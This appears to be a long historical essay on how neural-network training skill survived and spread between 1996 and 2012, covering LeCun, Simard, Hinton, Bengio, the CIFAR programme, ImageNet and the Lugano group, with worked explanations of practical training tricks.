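LeCun did not need to relearn his subject from scratch, and several circumstances probably helped. For one thing, his break from it was less complete than it looks from the dates. He and his colleagues finished the technical work on the check reader in 1996 but took two more years to write it up, so he was still going through the details in 1998.

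LeCun also kept his tools and one of his closest collaborators. He and Bottou wrote the first version of DjVu in SN, the simulator they had built for neural networks. DjVu included a program for separating the text on a page from the background, an image analysis problem close to reading checks. When LeCun returned to neural networks, he had been using much of the same software with Bottou for about fifteen years.

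The decline also helped LeCun, because so few people were working on convolutional networks that what he knew in 1996 had hardly gone out of date by 2002. An expert who took six years off from a fast-moving field would have much more to catch up on. LeCun also came back to faster computers. Simard and colleagues estimated in 2003 that hardware had become about thirty times faster than in similar experiments eight years earlier.

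LeCun also kept his confidence in convolutional networks. He told Intel that they always had the best scores on MNIST, a standard test that uses 70,000 images of handwritten digits, with SVMs very close behind. In the comparison that Simard and colleagues published, however, a type of SVM had the best earlier result, with 0.6 per cent errors, and the best earlier convolutional network had 0.7 per cent. Still, his old networks were close to the best on a public test, which gave him a better reason to return than faith alone.

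LeCun's break is a single case, so it shows that this kind of skill can survive six years of little use, but not how often it does. It is also a favourable case, because he was an unusually able researcher with a secure job in a neighbouring field. Historians interview the people who came back, and those who moved to other work in 1996 and stayed there are much harder to find.

### How many people were left

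Accounts of this period often suggest that only a handful of people kept working on neural networks. A computer vision researcher told Cardon and colleagues that five labs in the world knew how to make the networks work, and that his own lab couldn't train them. LeCun told Intel that others sometimes saw people like him as "marginal crazy people, who still clung to neural nets."

This can't be literally true. The journal *Neural Computation* was still appearing in 2000, and the contents list at ML Anthology includes an article by Shun-ichi Amari, who had worked on networks in Tokyo through the 1970s. Hinton notes in his lecture that psychologists still widely used backpropagation to model the mind, and that companies used it to detect credit card fraud. Simard and colleagues referred their readers to textbooks for how to build a standard network, and cited other groups that were still getting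 excellent results with neural networks on handwriting.

Most of these people, however, did different work from the five laboratories. Much of *Neural Computation* dealt with real nerve cells or with statistics. Plenty of engineers could train a standard network, which had one hidden layer. Convolutional networks had never been popular with engineers, and Simard and colleagues thought this was because they were hard to program. According to Hinton, toy examples aside, they were the only networks with several hidden layers that people could train to do impressive things.

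Many people could train a small network, but very few could train a deep one to recognise images. The figure of five comes from one person's recollection nearly two decades later, and it may well leave out people like Simard, who was training convolutional networks at Microsoft, or the engineers who maintained the check readers. Even if the real number was several times higher, it would still have been tiny compared with the number of people using SVMs.

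The usual list of survivors also depends on hindsight. Haigh names groups led by Hinton in Toronto, LeCun in New York, Bengio in Montreal and Jürgen Schmidhuber in Lugano, Switzerland. But in 2000 LeCun was working on document compression, and his New York group did not exist. Hinton spent a few years in Britain around this time before returning to Canada. For a while the skill depended on even fewer active laboratories than the list implies, and on people working elsewhere who were ready to return to it.

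Schmidhuber's group in Lugano kept neural network expertise alive independently of Bell Labs and Hinton's circle. It specialised in recurrent networks, which feed their own earlier results back in as they work through a sequence such as speech. Hinton remembered these as the most exciting use of backpropagation and the most disappointing, because the error signal faded as it passed back through many steps. In 1997 Schmidhuber and his former student Sepp Hochreiter published the long short-term memory network, which dealt with this problem by using an internal store for information it would need later. By 2010 the group was also training image networks on graphics chips. If LeCun had stayed in image compression for good, Switzerland would still have had people experienced in training difficult networks, though mostly of a different kind from his.

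## What practitioners knew and how they passed it on

In 1996, the year AT&T's break-up split up the Bell Labs group, neural network researchers held a workshop at NIPS to collect the practical tricks they used in training. Its organisers, Genevieve Orr and Klaus-Robert Müller, published a 432-page book from it, *Neural Networks: Tricks of the Trade* (1998). They wrote in the introduction (reprinted in the second edition, Montavon, Orr and Müller, 2012) that practitioners learned such tricks from experience and by word of mouth. The tricks were usually "hidden in people's heads" or in the back pages of conference papers, where space was short. Newcomers lost a lot of time trying to work out why their networks were so slow and performed so badly.

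LeCun, Bottou and the two editors make the same complaint in the opening chapter, *Efficient Backprop* (1998), that such tricks are "rarely exposed in serious technical publications". Since the editors co-wrote the chapter, it is hardly independent support. Some of the tricks had also been in print for years. Schraudolph and Sejnowski, for example, trace the practice of adjusting a unit's learning rate to its number of inputs to a 1986 publication, which a newcomer could have found only by knowing to look for it.

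### Scaling the inputs

One of the simplest tricks is to normalise the inputs. For each input, the practitioner subtracts its average and divides by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread. Every input then has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

Suppose a unit has two inputs that vary independently, one with a typical size of 1,000 and the other with a typical size of 1. Backpropagation calculates the gradient for each weight as

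∂*L*/∂*wᵢ* = δ*xᵢ*

where *xᵢ* is the input and δ is the unit's share of the blame. The gradient for the first weight is therefore about a thousand times larger. Changing that weight also has a thousand times more effect on the unit's output, so its ideal learning rate is about a million times lower. A rate that is safe for the first weight leaves the second almost still. After normalisation, one rate suits both.

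Subtracting the average matters for a different reason. If all the inputs to a unit are positive, the gradients of its weights all have the same sign for any one example, because each gradient is the same δ multiplied by a positive input. The weights therefore all rise or all fall together, and training can raise one and lower another only by zigzagging.

A program that skips input scaling still runs, and nothing in its output points to the inputs as the problem. Other advice also depends on this step. Bengio (2012) lists typical learning rates in *Practical Recommendations for Gradient-Based Training of Deep Architectures*, but he assumes that the reader has already scaled the inputs. Orr and Müller had warned in 1998 that some tricks work only in a particular context or in combination, so they advised readers not to use one from its summary alone.

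### Setting the starting weights

The weights need random starting values. If two units in a layer start with identical weights, they compute the same output, receive the same corrections and stay identical. A person still has to decide how large the random values should be.

The simplest case is a network of linear units, which add up their weighted inputs. Suppose each unit has *n* independent inputs and random weights, all with an average of 0, and the weights have a standard deviation of σ. The variance (the square of the spread) of the unit's output is then *n*σ² times the variance of its inputs. Each layer therefore multiplies the spread of the signal by σ√*n*, which is 10σ with 100 inputs per unit.

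| Standard deviation of the weights | Change in the signal's spread per layer | After 5 layers | After 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | × 0.5 | × 0.03 | × 0.001 |
| 0.1 | × 1 | × 1 | × 1 |
| 0.2 | × 2 | × 32 | × 1,024 |

At 0.05, almost none of the input signal reaches the output. If every layer has 100 units, the error signal fades just as much on the way back, which is the problem Hinton described in his lecture. At 0.2, both signals grow about a thousandfold. With S-shaped units, the input signal can't grow like that, but it pushes the units to the flat ends of their curves, where little of the error signal can pass back.

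A paper that reports "small random weights" could mean a scale of 0.05 or 0.1. In a ten-layer network with 400 inputs per unit, only 0.05 works. The scale that keeps signals steady from layer to layer is 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of inputs per unit, so the right value changes with the size of the layer.

### Choosing the learning rate

Bengio says the learning rate is often the single most important setting, and the one to adjust if there is time for only one. He offers 0.01 as a default for standard networks but says it would be foolish to rely on it alone. Typical values range from a millionth to 1.

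A network with a single weight shows why training fails when the learning rate is too high. If the loss is ½*hw*², where *w* is the weight and *h* is the curvature, each step of gradient descent multiplies *w* by 1 − η*h*, where η is the learning rate. The best rate is 1/*h*, which reaches the minimum at *w* = 0 in one step. Above 2/*h*, twice the best rate, each step ends farther from the minimum than it began, and the loss grows.

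Bengio reports that the best learning rate for real networks is usually within a factor of two of the highest rate that doesn't make the loss diverge. He suggests starting with a high rate and dividing it by three until training is stable. This is only a rough guide, because the curvature of the loss differs from weight to weight and changes during training. Some methods estimate the curvature and adjust each step to suit it, but LeCun and colleagues show that most of the classical ones are impractical for large networks.

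A learning rate that is much too high is easy to notice, but one that is ten times too low is harder to spot because the loss still falls smoothly, just more slowly. A beginner who sees slow, steady improvement may blame the data or the design of the network.

### Checking the gradients

A neural network may still learn when someone programs backpropagation by hand and gets a derivative wrong. Simard and colleagues wrote in 2003 that incorrect code sometimes gives reasonable results because learning algorithms tend to be robust even to bugs.

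The remedy is to calculate the gradient a second way. The programmer moves one weight up and down by a small amount ε, runs the network each time and computes

(*L*(*w* + ε) − *L*(*w* − ε)) / 2ε

This should match the ∂*L*/∂*w* that backpropagation gives. The method is far too slow for training, since it takes two runs of the network per weight, but it works well as a test. Simard and colleagues built a similar check into each module of their software. If a large module failed, they tested its parts until they found the faulty one, and they say this saved them considerable time.

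They also printed their settings, which don't seem to work if taken literally. They changed each number by 10⁻¹² and required agreement to 10⁻¹⁰. On a computer that stores numbers to about 16 digits, a change that small leaves only about four reliable digits in the resulting difference, so correct code would fail the test. A step of about 10⁻⁵ in each direction comes much closer to the accuracy they wanted. An experienced programmer would probably notice this quickly, but a beginner might spend days looking for a nonexistent bug.

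### Simard's simple network

Simard and his colleagues at Microsoft thought research on neural networks had slowed because people believed that training them took "arcane black magic". They used MNIST, a public test of handwritten digit recognition, to try to show that this belief was wrong.

Their convolutional network had five feature detectors in its first layer and 50 in its second, followed by 100 hidden units and ten outputs, one for each digit. They left out several refinements that specialists used, such as momentum, which carries over part of each training step into the next, because these hadn't helped when tested on images set aside for the purpose. They thought some of the refinements had been ways to cope with slow computers.

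"Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis" (2003) describes a larger training set as more important than any refinement, and explains how to make new images by distorting the old ones. A program gave every pixel a small random shift, then smoothed the shifts so that neighbouring pixels moved together. The result looks like the same digit written in a slightly shakier hand.

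| Network | Distortion of the training images | Errors on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | None | 1.6% |
| Fully connected | Simple, such as shifting and rotating | 1.1% |
| Fully connected | Elastic (smoothed random shifts) | 0.7% |
| Convolutional | Simple | 0.6% |
| Convolutional | Elastic | 0.4% |

The best network misread about 40 of the 10,000 MNIST test images, the lowest reported error its designers knew of on that dataset. The distortions made about as much difference as the convolutional design did.

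The experiment shows that a good recipe can be short, but a beginner might not have found this one. Simard had trained these networks at Bell Labs, and knowing which refinements to drop is a form of expertise. The elastic distortions were also new, and somebody had to find their two settings by experiment.

Part of the recipe also worked only for a network of this shape. The starting weights had a standard deviation of 0.05 in every layer, the value that fails in the ten-layer example. The units here had between 25 and 1,250 inputs, depending on the layer. By the same arithmetic, three of the four layers shrink the signal and one enlarges it, so about an eighth of it reaches the output. A reader who copied 0.05 into a network with ten layers of 100 units would have failed and could not have learned why from the recipe.

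### Building the network from print

We can better test whether the skill was tacit or just unwritten by asking whether a stranger could learn it by reading. In 2006, Mike O'Neill, a patent attorney who programmed as a hobby, built a convolutional network from two of LeCun's publications and the paper by Simard and colleagues. He described the work in CodeProject's *Neural Network for Recognition of Handwritten Digits* (2006) and complained that none of the papers included code.

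O'Neill's network worked, but not very well at first. Without distorted images, he couldn't get the error rate below 1.40 per cent. By his account, LeCun had reported 0.89 per cent without them, and O'Neill never found out why his own result was worse. With distortions, a 24-hour run brought the error rate down to 1.14 per cent. He then tried different learning rates over several long runs. He worked out one promising rate from his graphs, but 15 more passes through the data produced almost no improvement.

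A 42-hour run finally reached an error of 0.86 per cent. O'Neill suspected that the distortions were by then holding the network back, so he finished with five passes on undistorted images, which lowered the error to 0.74 per cent. This was slightly better than the 0.82 per cent that LeCun had reported with distortions. The runs O'Neill described took more than 100 hours of computing in total. LeCun had published a schedule for lowering the learning rate, and O'Neill admitted that it might have been better to follow the experts' advice.

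His final figure is somewhat too favourable, because he kept adjusting the settings after seeing results on the test images. He also dismissed Simard and colleagues' 0.4 per cent as a benchmark because he misread their paper and thought they had never used the official test set. According to the paper, they chose their settings on 10,000 of the training images and then reported results on the test set.

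Even so, O'Neill succeeded with a network where nobody in Collins's study had succeeded with a laser. Most of the skill for this task therefore seems to have been unwritten, and he could work out what the papers left out by trial and error. It helped that his materials were free and that he could use a public test to check whether each change had worked. A conversation with Simard would probably have saved him most of those 100 hours, so contact with experts was valuable even where it wasn't essential.

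O'Neill published his untidy code, and another CodeProject contributor rewrote it in a different programming language. But in 2014 a reader who wanted to recognise letters as well as digits asked on the original page whether there was any principle for choosing the size of each layer, and whether changing only the last one would be enough. The code worked well for digits, but it didn't contain the answers to his questions.

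### Guides with numbers in them

Hinton (2010) explains in *A Practical Guide to Training Restricted Boltzmann Machines* that shared code records every decision its author made, but not the reasons for them or how small changes would affect the results. The code doesn't help a novice choose settings for a new task.

Hinton wrote his guide to share what his Toronto group had learned over several years about training restricted Boltzmann machines. A restricted Boltzmann machine has one layer of units for the data and one hidden layer, and it learns patterns in unlabeled examples. Researchers trained these machines one at a time and stacked them to make deep networks. Most of the guide's sections on settings end with a recipe that includes numbers. For example, Hinton suggests processing about ten examples between updates, and starting momentum at 0.5 before raising it to 0.9.

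Hinton credits several of these rules to conversations. He learned from the researcher Max Welling in 2002, eight years before the guide, that each update should be about a thousandth the size of the weights. A beginner can use this rule to notice a learning rate that is too low. Other rules came from Vinod Nair in 2007 and Tijmen Tieleman in 2008. Hinton also thought that some published failures probably came from a learning rate that was much too high. If he was right, other researchers had mistaken those failures for evidence against the method.

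Hinton's recipe sets the standard deviation of the starting weights to 0.01. In the ten-layer network above, that value would cut the signal to a tenth of its size at every layer. It does no harm in a restricted Boltzmann machine, because training deals with one layer at a time and the signal never has to pass through several untrained layers.

In the same year, Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, asked why ordinary training did so badly when all the layers of a deep network started from random weights. They proposed drawing each weight evenly from the range −*r* to *r*, where

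*r* = √(6 / (*n*ᵢₙ + *n*ₒᵤₜ))

Here *n*ᵢₙ is the number of inputs to each unit and *n*ₒᵤₜ is the number of units each one feeds. The standard deviation of the weights is *r*/√3. With 100 units in every layer, this is 0.1, the value that keeps the signal steady. When layers differ in size, the forward signal and the error signal require different values to stay steady, so the formula is a compromise. Bengio gives a version four times larger for units whose S-curve runs from 0 to 1, because that curve at its steepest has a quarter of the slope of the one that runs from −1 to 1.

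Fleuret quotes one of the paper's results in his lecture slides, *Parameter initialization*. On a difficult image task, a five-layer network with the new starting weights got 50.47 per cent of the test images wrong, compared with 59.47 per cent for a support vector machine. The deep network was trained from random weights, which many researchers had thought impractical, and it beat the support vector machine. Both error rates are high, however, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the formula.

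LeCun and his colleagues had already recommended the forward half of this rule, a standard deviation of 1/√*n*, in 1998. But in 2010 Glorot and Bengio described a different rule as common, which was to draw each weight uniformly from the range −1/√*n* to 1/√*n*. These weights have a standard deviation of only about 0.58/√*n*, so the signal loses more than 40 per cent of its spread at every layer. Publishing a better rule was evidently not enough to make people use it. Few people were training deep networks in 1998, and a poor choice does little harm in a network with one hidden layer, so most readers had no strong reason to care.

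Bengio's 2012 chapter covers the widest range of decisions, and some of his advice makes a decision unnecessary. His group found that with the starting-weight formula, it no longer had to adjust the starting weights by hand. Practitioners also don't have to decide how long to train if the program regularly tests the network on images it isn't learning from and keeps the version with the lowest error. With this safeguard, layers that are too large do little harm beyond requiring more computation.

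Bengio admitted that the remaining choices could make training look like an art, and he proposed replacing some of the practitioner's judgement with computing power, using a cluster of computers to try many combinations of settings and keep the best. But ten settings with three values each give 59,049 combinations, and Bengio considered three values too few. He preferred trying random combinations to working through a full grid. Someone still has to decide which settings to vary and over what range, and he recommended basing the range on previous experience.

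Montavon and colleagues collected much of this in their 2012 edition, which grew to 769 pages. The contributors included Hinton, Bengio, Bottou and Schmidhuber, so a newcomer could now read advice from several of the groups that had kept training difficult networks. Bengio cautioned that much of the advice had never been formally tested and that research groups sometimes disagreed.

### Software that does the calculus

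Software libraries spread another part of the skill, because people could use them without understanding how they worked. LeCun and Bottou's simulator SN had grown into Lush, and Ronan Collobert and others had developed Torch. In both, a programmer builds a network from ready-made modules. Each module computes its output and passes errors back, so the programmer can connect modules in a new arrangement without working out the derivatives again. Simard's group at Microsoft had built something similar for its own use.

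Theano, which came from Bengio's laboratory in Montreal, automated more of the work. The user writes a formula for the loss, which Theano stores as a graph of simple operations, such as additions and multiplications. Theano then applies the rules of calculus to produce a second graph for the gradient, and simplifies the result, for instance by removing repeated calculations and rearranging steps that would cause rounding errors. Bengio thought that code with hand-written derivatives tended to be long and brittle.

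Most Theano users therefore did not need to check gradients unless they were adding a new kind of operation. Computing gradients had taken care and experience, and with the library it took one line of code. Bengio's laboratory also published tutorials with working examples that followed several of his recommendations. Someone who copied an example got sensible starting weights, even if they had never heard that choosing them was a problem.

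The libraries helped much less with decisions that depend on the task. A correct gradient doesn't help in choosing the learning rate, and Theano will train a network on badly scaled inputs without warning the user.

### What a newcomer still had to learn from others

By 2012 a careful reader with a good computer could learn to train a standard network without a teacher, but diagnosing failures was harder to learn that way. Hinton wrote that a novice needs to be able to relate failures to the decisions that caused them, and his guide shows how hard this is to teach in writing. One common measure of progress in training a restricted Boltzmann machine is its reconstruction error, or how far its reproductions of the training data differ from the originals. Hinton advises, "Use it but don't trust it", because this error can fall while the model gets worse.

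Hinton recommends looking at pictures instead. One shows, in shades of grey, how active each hidden unit is for each example. The picture should look completely random when learning is going well, and a visible line can mean that a unit never switches on or that one example activates too many units. Hinton can describe the picture, but recognising signs of a slight problem takes practice, as diagnosis did for Polanyi's medical students. Practising beside somebody who has seen many such pictures is quicker.

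The guides left some things unexplained because the experts didn't understand them either. Bengio mentions a type of network that trains well in one exact form but often trains badly if that form is changed slightly, "for reasons that remain to be understood." Researchers in the laboratory knew which form to use because they had tried the others. Their failed attempts were unlikely to appear in a paper, but a new student could hear about them over lunch or at the summer schools that the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) paid for.

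A newcomer also had to judge when to give up. After his first long run, O'Neill worried that his network might be unable to learn more. He kept going partly because he knew that LeCun had done better with a similar design. On a new problem there is no earlier result to aim for, and a network that has reached its limit can look just like one trained with a bad learning rate. Someone who has trained many similar networks is more likely to tell them apart.

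## The CIFAR programme and the laboratories around it, 2004 to 2012

In 2004 neural network researchers struggled to get their papers accepted, but by the end of 2012 one of their networks had won the best-known contest in computer vision by a wide margin. During those years Hinton, LeCun and Bengio all belonged to a small programme of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR). They and CIFAR have given the programme much of the credit for this change. How much it deserves depends on what it paid for and what other laboratories achieved without it.

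### An institute without laboratories

CIFAR opened in 1982 and has no laboratories. It brings together members who keep their jobs at universities in Canada and abroad. An evaluation by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2017), the government department that has helped to fund CIFAR since 1987, describes two or three meetings a year for each programme and some research money for each member. Programmes last five years, and CIFAR can renew them after a panel of outside researchers has reviewed them. Mann (2019) reports in *CIFAR adds four new programs to portfolio of international research teams* that members use the meetings to present unpublished or unfinished work for the others to criticise. Such meetings suit a technique whose failures are rarely published. Both sources date from more than a decade after 2004, so some details may have changed.

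CIFAR's first programme, in 1983, was Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and Society. CIFAR's online timeline, *It's only impossible until it's not*, lists Hinton in the first cohort, but he was working in the United States at the time. Hinton told CIFAR that he came to Canada in 1987, partly because it had offered him a fellowship, which let him pursue research alongside his teaching at Toronto. *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024) gives the same year and notes that Canada's national science grant agency also supported him. The programme contributed mainly to computer vision and knowledge representation, a branch of symbolic AI, so Hinton was something of an outsider in it.

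This programme's end date is less clear. According to the timeline, it ran for about a decade, and Hinton still held a CIFAR fellowship in 1992, so it probably ended in the mid-1990s. CIFAR would then have had no AI programme for roughly ten years.

Hinton's group was active around the start of that gap. An undated roster of the University of Toronto's *Neural Network Research Group*, apparently from the mid-1990s, lists a postdoc and six graduate students, including Brendan Frey, and names Richard Zemel as a former member. Both later joined the 2004 programme, so CIFAR was partly reassembling people Hinton had trained.

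### Half a million dollars a year

In 2004 Hinton, Bengio, the vision researcher David Fleet and others persuaded CIFAR to start a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. They proposed to study how the brain learns and interprets what it sees, and to build machines that learn in similar ways. Hinton led the programme for ten years. Early members included LeCun, Andrew Ng, Sebastian Seung, Max Welling and Nando de Freitas. Mel Silverman, the CIFAR official who recommended the programme, was a physician and so had less reason than a computer scientist to share the field's low opinion of neural networks.

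Accounts of the programme's cost vary. Hemmadi (2023), in *Rogue to vogue*, reports that CIFAR committed 2.5 million Canadian dollars over five years. Other press accounts give either $400,000 or about $10 million over ten years. Hemmadi's figure is the most useful because it has a starting date and a term that matches CIFAR's five-year cycle.

Industry Canada's *Evaluation of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research* (2013) allows a rough check of these figures. The federal government gave CIFAR $25 million over the five years to 2012, about a third of its revenue, so CIFAR had about $15 million a year for everything it did. It had 14 programmes in 2017, and if it had a similar number earlier, the average programme cost at most about $1 million a year. Half a million a year is plausible for a new one. At that rate, the total could have reached $10 million over ten years if the second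 term cost three times as much as the first. The $400,000 figure may be the cost of a single year.

Half a million dollars a year could not have supported the members' laboratories. Sandusky names ten early members, apart from Ruslan Salakhutdinov, who had not yet started his doctorate. An equal split would have given each of them $50,000 a year, perhaps enough for a student or two, with nothing left for travel or teaching. The members' universities paid their salaries, and other funders paid for most of their research. The 2017 evaluators found it hard to credit CIFAR with particular results because most of its projects had other funders too, and members often contributed through their main jobs.

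CIFAR's money mainly paid for contact between researchers and gave them some freedom to choose what to work on. The federal grant did not specify which programmes CIFAR should support, so no official in Ottawa had to decide whether neural networks were worth funding. One aim of the grant, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Grants and Contributions*, was to attract skilled researchers to Canada and keep them there.

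### The summer schools

The programme held its first summer school in Toronto in 2005, with 28 participants chosen by competition. Salakhutdinov remembers the early schools as smaller, with about 15 people in a conference room at the computer science department. The schools lasted about five days. Professors gave tutorials, students presented their own research, and everyone wrote code in the afternoons.

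Hinton's lectures in the first year started with standard statistical methods and ended with a method for training deep networks. The reading list (CIAR, 2005, the institute's name until 2006) includes the paper on this method by Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh, which was still under review at a journal. So the students could learn the method from one of its inventors, and perhaps try it with him in the room, the year before the paper appeared.

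The schools covered the brain as well as how to train networks. The programme for CIFAR's *Neural Computation & Adaptive Perception Summer School* (2007) included Bengio on deep architectures, Hinton on restricted Boltzmann machines, Bruno Olshausen on biological vision, and Hugh Wilson on what happens when the two eyes see different images. As in the 1970s, an interest in the brain helped draw people to networks.

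For Hugo Larochelle, then one of Bengio's students, the main benefit of the schools was meeting other people in the field. A reviewer of his first deep learning paper had found the ideas interesting but rejected it because it used neural networks. Ilya Sutskever, Raquel Urtasun and Roland Memisevic also attended. The programme chose its students carefully, so their later success partly reflects good selection, and some would have done well without the programme.

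### Training one layer at a time

Salakhutdinov was working at a bank in Toronto in 2005 when he ran into Hinton, his old professor, on the street. Hinton took him to his office to show him the new method, and Salakhutdinov left banking to do a doctorate on it.

The method, pre-training, was meant to solve the old problem of the fading error signal. It starts by training a restricted Boltzmann machine, the two-layer network from Hinton's 2010 guide, on unlabelled images. This takes four steps.

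1. The program shows the machine an image. Each hidden unit *j* switches on with probability σ(*bⱼ* + Σ*ᵢ* *vᵢwᵢⱼ*), where *vᵢ* is the value of pixel *i*, *wᵢⱼ* is the weight between them, *bⱼ* is an adjustable number for that unit, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1.
2. The machine uses the same weights in reverse to reconstruct the image from the hidden units.
3. The program works out the hidden units again, this time from the reconstruction.
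4. It changes each weight by η(⟨*vᵢhⱼ*⟩ for real images − ⟨*vᵢhⱼ*⟩ for reconstructions), where η is the learning rate, *hⱼ* is 1 if the hidden unit is on and 0 if it is off, and the angle brackets mean an average over many images.

Suppose a pixel and a hidden unit are on together in 60 per cent of real images but 75 per cent of reconstructions. The difference is −0.15, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the weight between them falls by 0.015. It falls because the machine was turning them on together too often. The weight stops changing when the two percentages match.

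Once the first machine has learned, the program fixes its weights and uses the activity of its hidden units as training data for a second machine. The first might detect short strokes and the second combinations of strokes. After several layers, the program adds outputs for the labels and uses ordinary backpropagation to adjust the whole stack. Backpropagation then has to change the weights much less, because every layer already carries information about the images. Most of the learning also needs no labels, which were scarce.

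Hinton and his co-authors also showed that, under certain conditions, adding a layer raises a guaranteed minimum for how well the network models its data. This gave the method some of the theory that advocates of support vector machines had found lacking in neural networks. Salakhutdinov says it was the mathematics that convinced him.

### The workshop that NIPS turned down

Members of the programme usually held a workshop around the time of NIPS, which then met in Vancouver. In 2007 they applied to make it an official part of the conference. The organisers refused, but the members held it anyway with CIFAR's money. LeCun, who regards this "pirate workshop" as the real rebirth of the field, told Mitchell that hundreds of people came.

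By then the group was calling its subject "deep learning". LeCun says they chose a new name because people still made fun of neural nets. McDermott had predicted this kind of renaming. Schmidhuber (2015), in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, traces the phrase to 1986 in machine learning and to 2000 in neural networks.

LeCun thinks the growing community also changed how conferences judged papers. Before about 2007, reviewers who knew little about neural networks rejected most of the group's submissions. Afterwards, enough people were interested in the field for a paper to reach a reviewer who understood it. No single laboratory could have produced this benefit by doing better research. The account seems plausible, but it rests on an organiser's recollection, and other things, including the results, were improving at the same time.

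The change took several years to reach computer vision. In 2011 LeCun's group submitted a paper to CVPR, a leading vision conference. The paper described a convolutional network that labelled every pixel of a photograph with the kind of object it belonged to. By LeCun's account, the network matched or beat the best existing methods and ran fifty times faster than its nearest rival. All three reviews were very negative. One reviewer asked why anyone would learn the features of an image when they could design them by hand. ICML, a machine learning conference, accepted the paper.

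### Speech first, then photographs

Neural networks made their first commercially important advance in speech recognition. In 2009 Hinton's group in Toronto used a deep network for acoustic modelling, which means identifying the speech sounds in a recording. Hinton told Mitchell that the network was only a bit better than the best existing technology, but the speech groups at IBM, Microsoft and Google switched to neural networks, and by 2012 Google was using one in its Android phones.

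Hinton attributes the early success in speech recognition to data. The Pentagon's research agency had funded large collections of recordings so that it could compare systems, and these gave researchers millions of examples, while computer vision had nothing comparable. The networks also ran on graphics chips designed for video games. A former student had told Hinton about these chips in about 2006. At NIPS in 2009, Hinton told an audience of about a thousand that the chips would make a neural network run about thirty times faster. He then asked the manufacturer, Nvidia, for a free one, and it declined.

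Vision researchers got their large dataset from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li's group had assembled. Its annual contest used more than a million of them, in 1,000 categories. LeCun saw that a convolutional network could win, but none of the students and postdocs he asked wanted to try. In Toronto, Sutskever had the same idea and wanted a fellow student, Alex Krizhevsky, to work on it. Krizhevsky was an exceptional programmer who had already trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images named after the institute. Hinton bought him two graphics chips, which Krizhevsky kept in his bedroom.

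Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton's network was a much larger version of the kind LeCun had built at Bell Labs, with several changes, three of which show how far practice had moved from the 2006 method.

- Its units passed on any positive total unchanged and turned any negative total into zero. An S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 has a slope of at most a quarter, which shrinks the error signal at every layer. These units have a slope of 1 whenever they are on.
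- The program trained on large patches cut from different parts of each photograph. An object therefore appeared in many positions, and one photograph gave many examples.
- During training the program switched off a random selection of hidden units at each step, a technique called dropout. Units could not rely on particular partners, which made the network less likely to memorise its examples. Hinton says dropout improved the result by about one percentage point.

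The contest allowed five guesses for each photograph and counted an error if none was right. The best conventional systems had levelled off at an error rate of about 25 per cent. The Toronto network's rate was 15 or 16 per cent, depending on the method of counting. Krizhevsky presented the result to a packed room at a workshop in Florence that autumn. According to LeCun, Krizhevsky didn't explain what a convolutional network was, and only a handful of the people there knew.

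The network learned from labels by ordinary backpropagation, starting from random weights. It used no layer-by-layer pre-training.

### Lugano's results on graphics chips

Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Lugano had been winning image contests with similar networks for more than a year. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Ciresan, Meier and colleagues, February 2011) described convolutional networks that ran on graphics chips and learned entirely from labelled examples. The networks misread 0.35 per cent of the MNIST digits, slightly fewer than the 0.4 per cent that Simard's group had reported in 2003. They also misclassified 19.51 per cent of the images in CIFAR-10, a dataset from Toronto, though the Lugano group had developed its method separately.

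According to Schmidhuber's critique, the Lugano system made half as many errors as people at a traffic sign contest in August 2011, and a third as many as the next best program. LeCun co-authored that program. Schmidhuber's page *Deep Learning Wins Contest on Mitosis Detection in Breast Cancer Histological Images* lists the contest as one of four in a row that the group's networks won before the ImageNet result.

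| Year | Laboratories in the CIFAR programme | Lugano |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Layer-by-layer pre-training (Toronto) | |
| 2007 | Unofficial workshop at NIPS | Recurrent networks beat older speech recognisers on some tasks |
| 2009 | Speech recognition (Toronto) | Recurrent networks win three handwriting contests |
| 2010 | Better rule for starting weights (Montreal) | Record on MNIST with plain backpropagation on graphics chips |
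| 2011 | | Wins contests on Chinese handwriting and traffic signs |
| 2012 | Wins ImageNet (Toronto) | Wins contests on outlining nerve cells and finding dividing cancer cells |

Schmidhuber has an obvious interest in this record, but it doesn't depend on his memory. In a notice from March 2012, months before the ImageNet result, he listed the group's wins to date and added that the method needed no unsupervised pre-training (Schmidhuber, 2012).

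Others had also run convolutional networks on graphics chips before the Lugano laboratory did. *What are the first successful convolutional neural networks trained on a GPU?*, a page on the machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka's website, lists earlier programs from 2006, 2009 and 2010, though it describes them as less flexible. The 2006 program came from Microsoft, where Simard was still working on convolutional networks.

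### The dispute over credit

In 2015 LeCun, Bengio and Hinton wrote in *Nature* that researchers whom CIFAR had brought together revived interest in deep networks around 2006. Schmidhuber called this misleading. He pointed out that the Ukrainian mathematician Alexey Ivakhnenko had described a network with eight layers in 1971, and that Sven Behnke had trained deep convolutional networks to repair damaged images by 2003. Schmidhuber pre-trained stacks of recurrent networks without labels in the early 1990s and largely replaced that method with supervised training later in the decade. Swiss, German and European agencies paid for his work.

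Schmidhuber is right that pre-training was not new in 2006 and that the CIFAR group was not alone in working on deep networks. But the sentence in *Nature* was about who revived interest, and an earlier invention doesn't show who did that. Few researchers in 2006 were following Ivakhnenko's work. Schmidhuber's better objection concerns the contest wins of 2011, because winning contests can also revive interest, and those wins had nothing to do with CIFAR's programme.

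He went further in *My First Deep Learning System of 1991* (2013), writing that groups at Toronto, Stanford and Google had adopted Lugano's networks. The Toronto paper describes its layout as somewhat similar to one of Lugano's. However, Toronto and Lugano were both building on LeCun's convolutional network, and Krizhevsky wrote his own code for graphics chips. Lugano's network came first, but the resemblance is weak evidence that Toronto needed its example.

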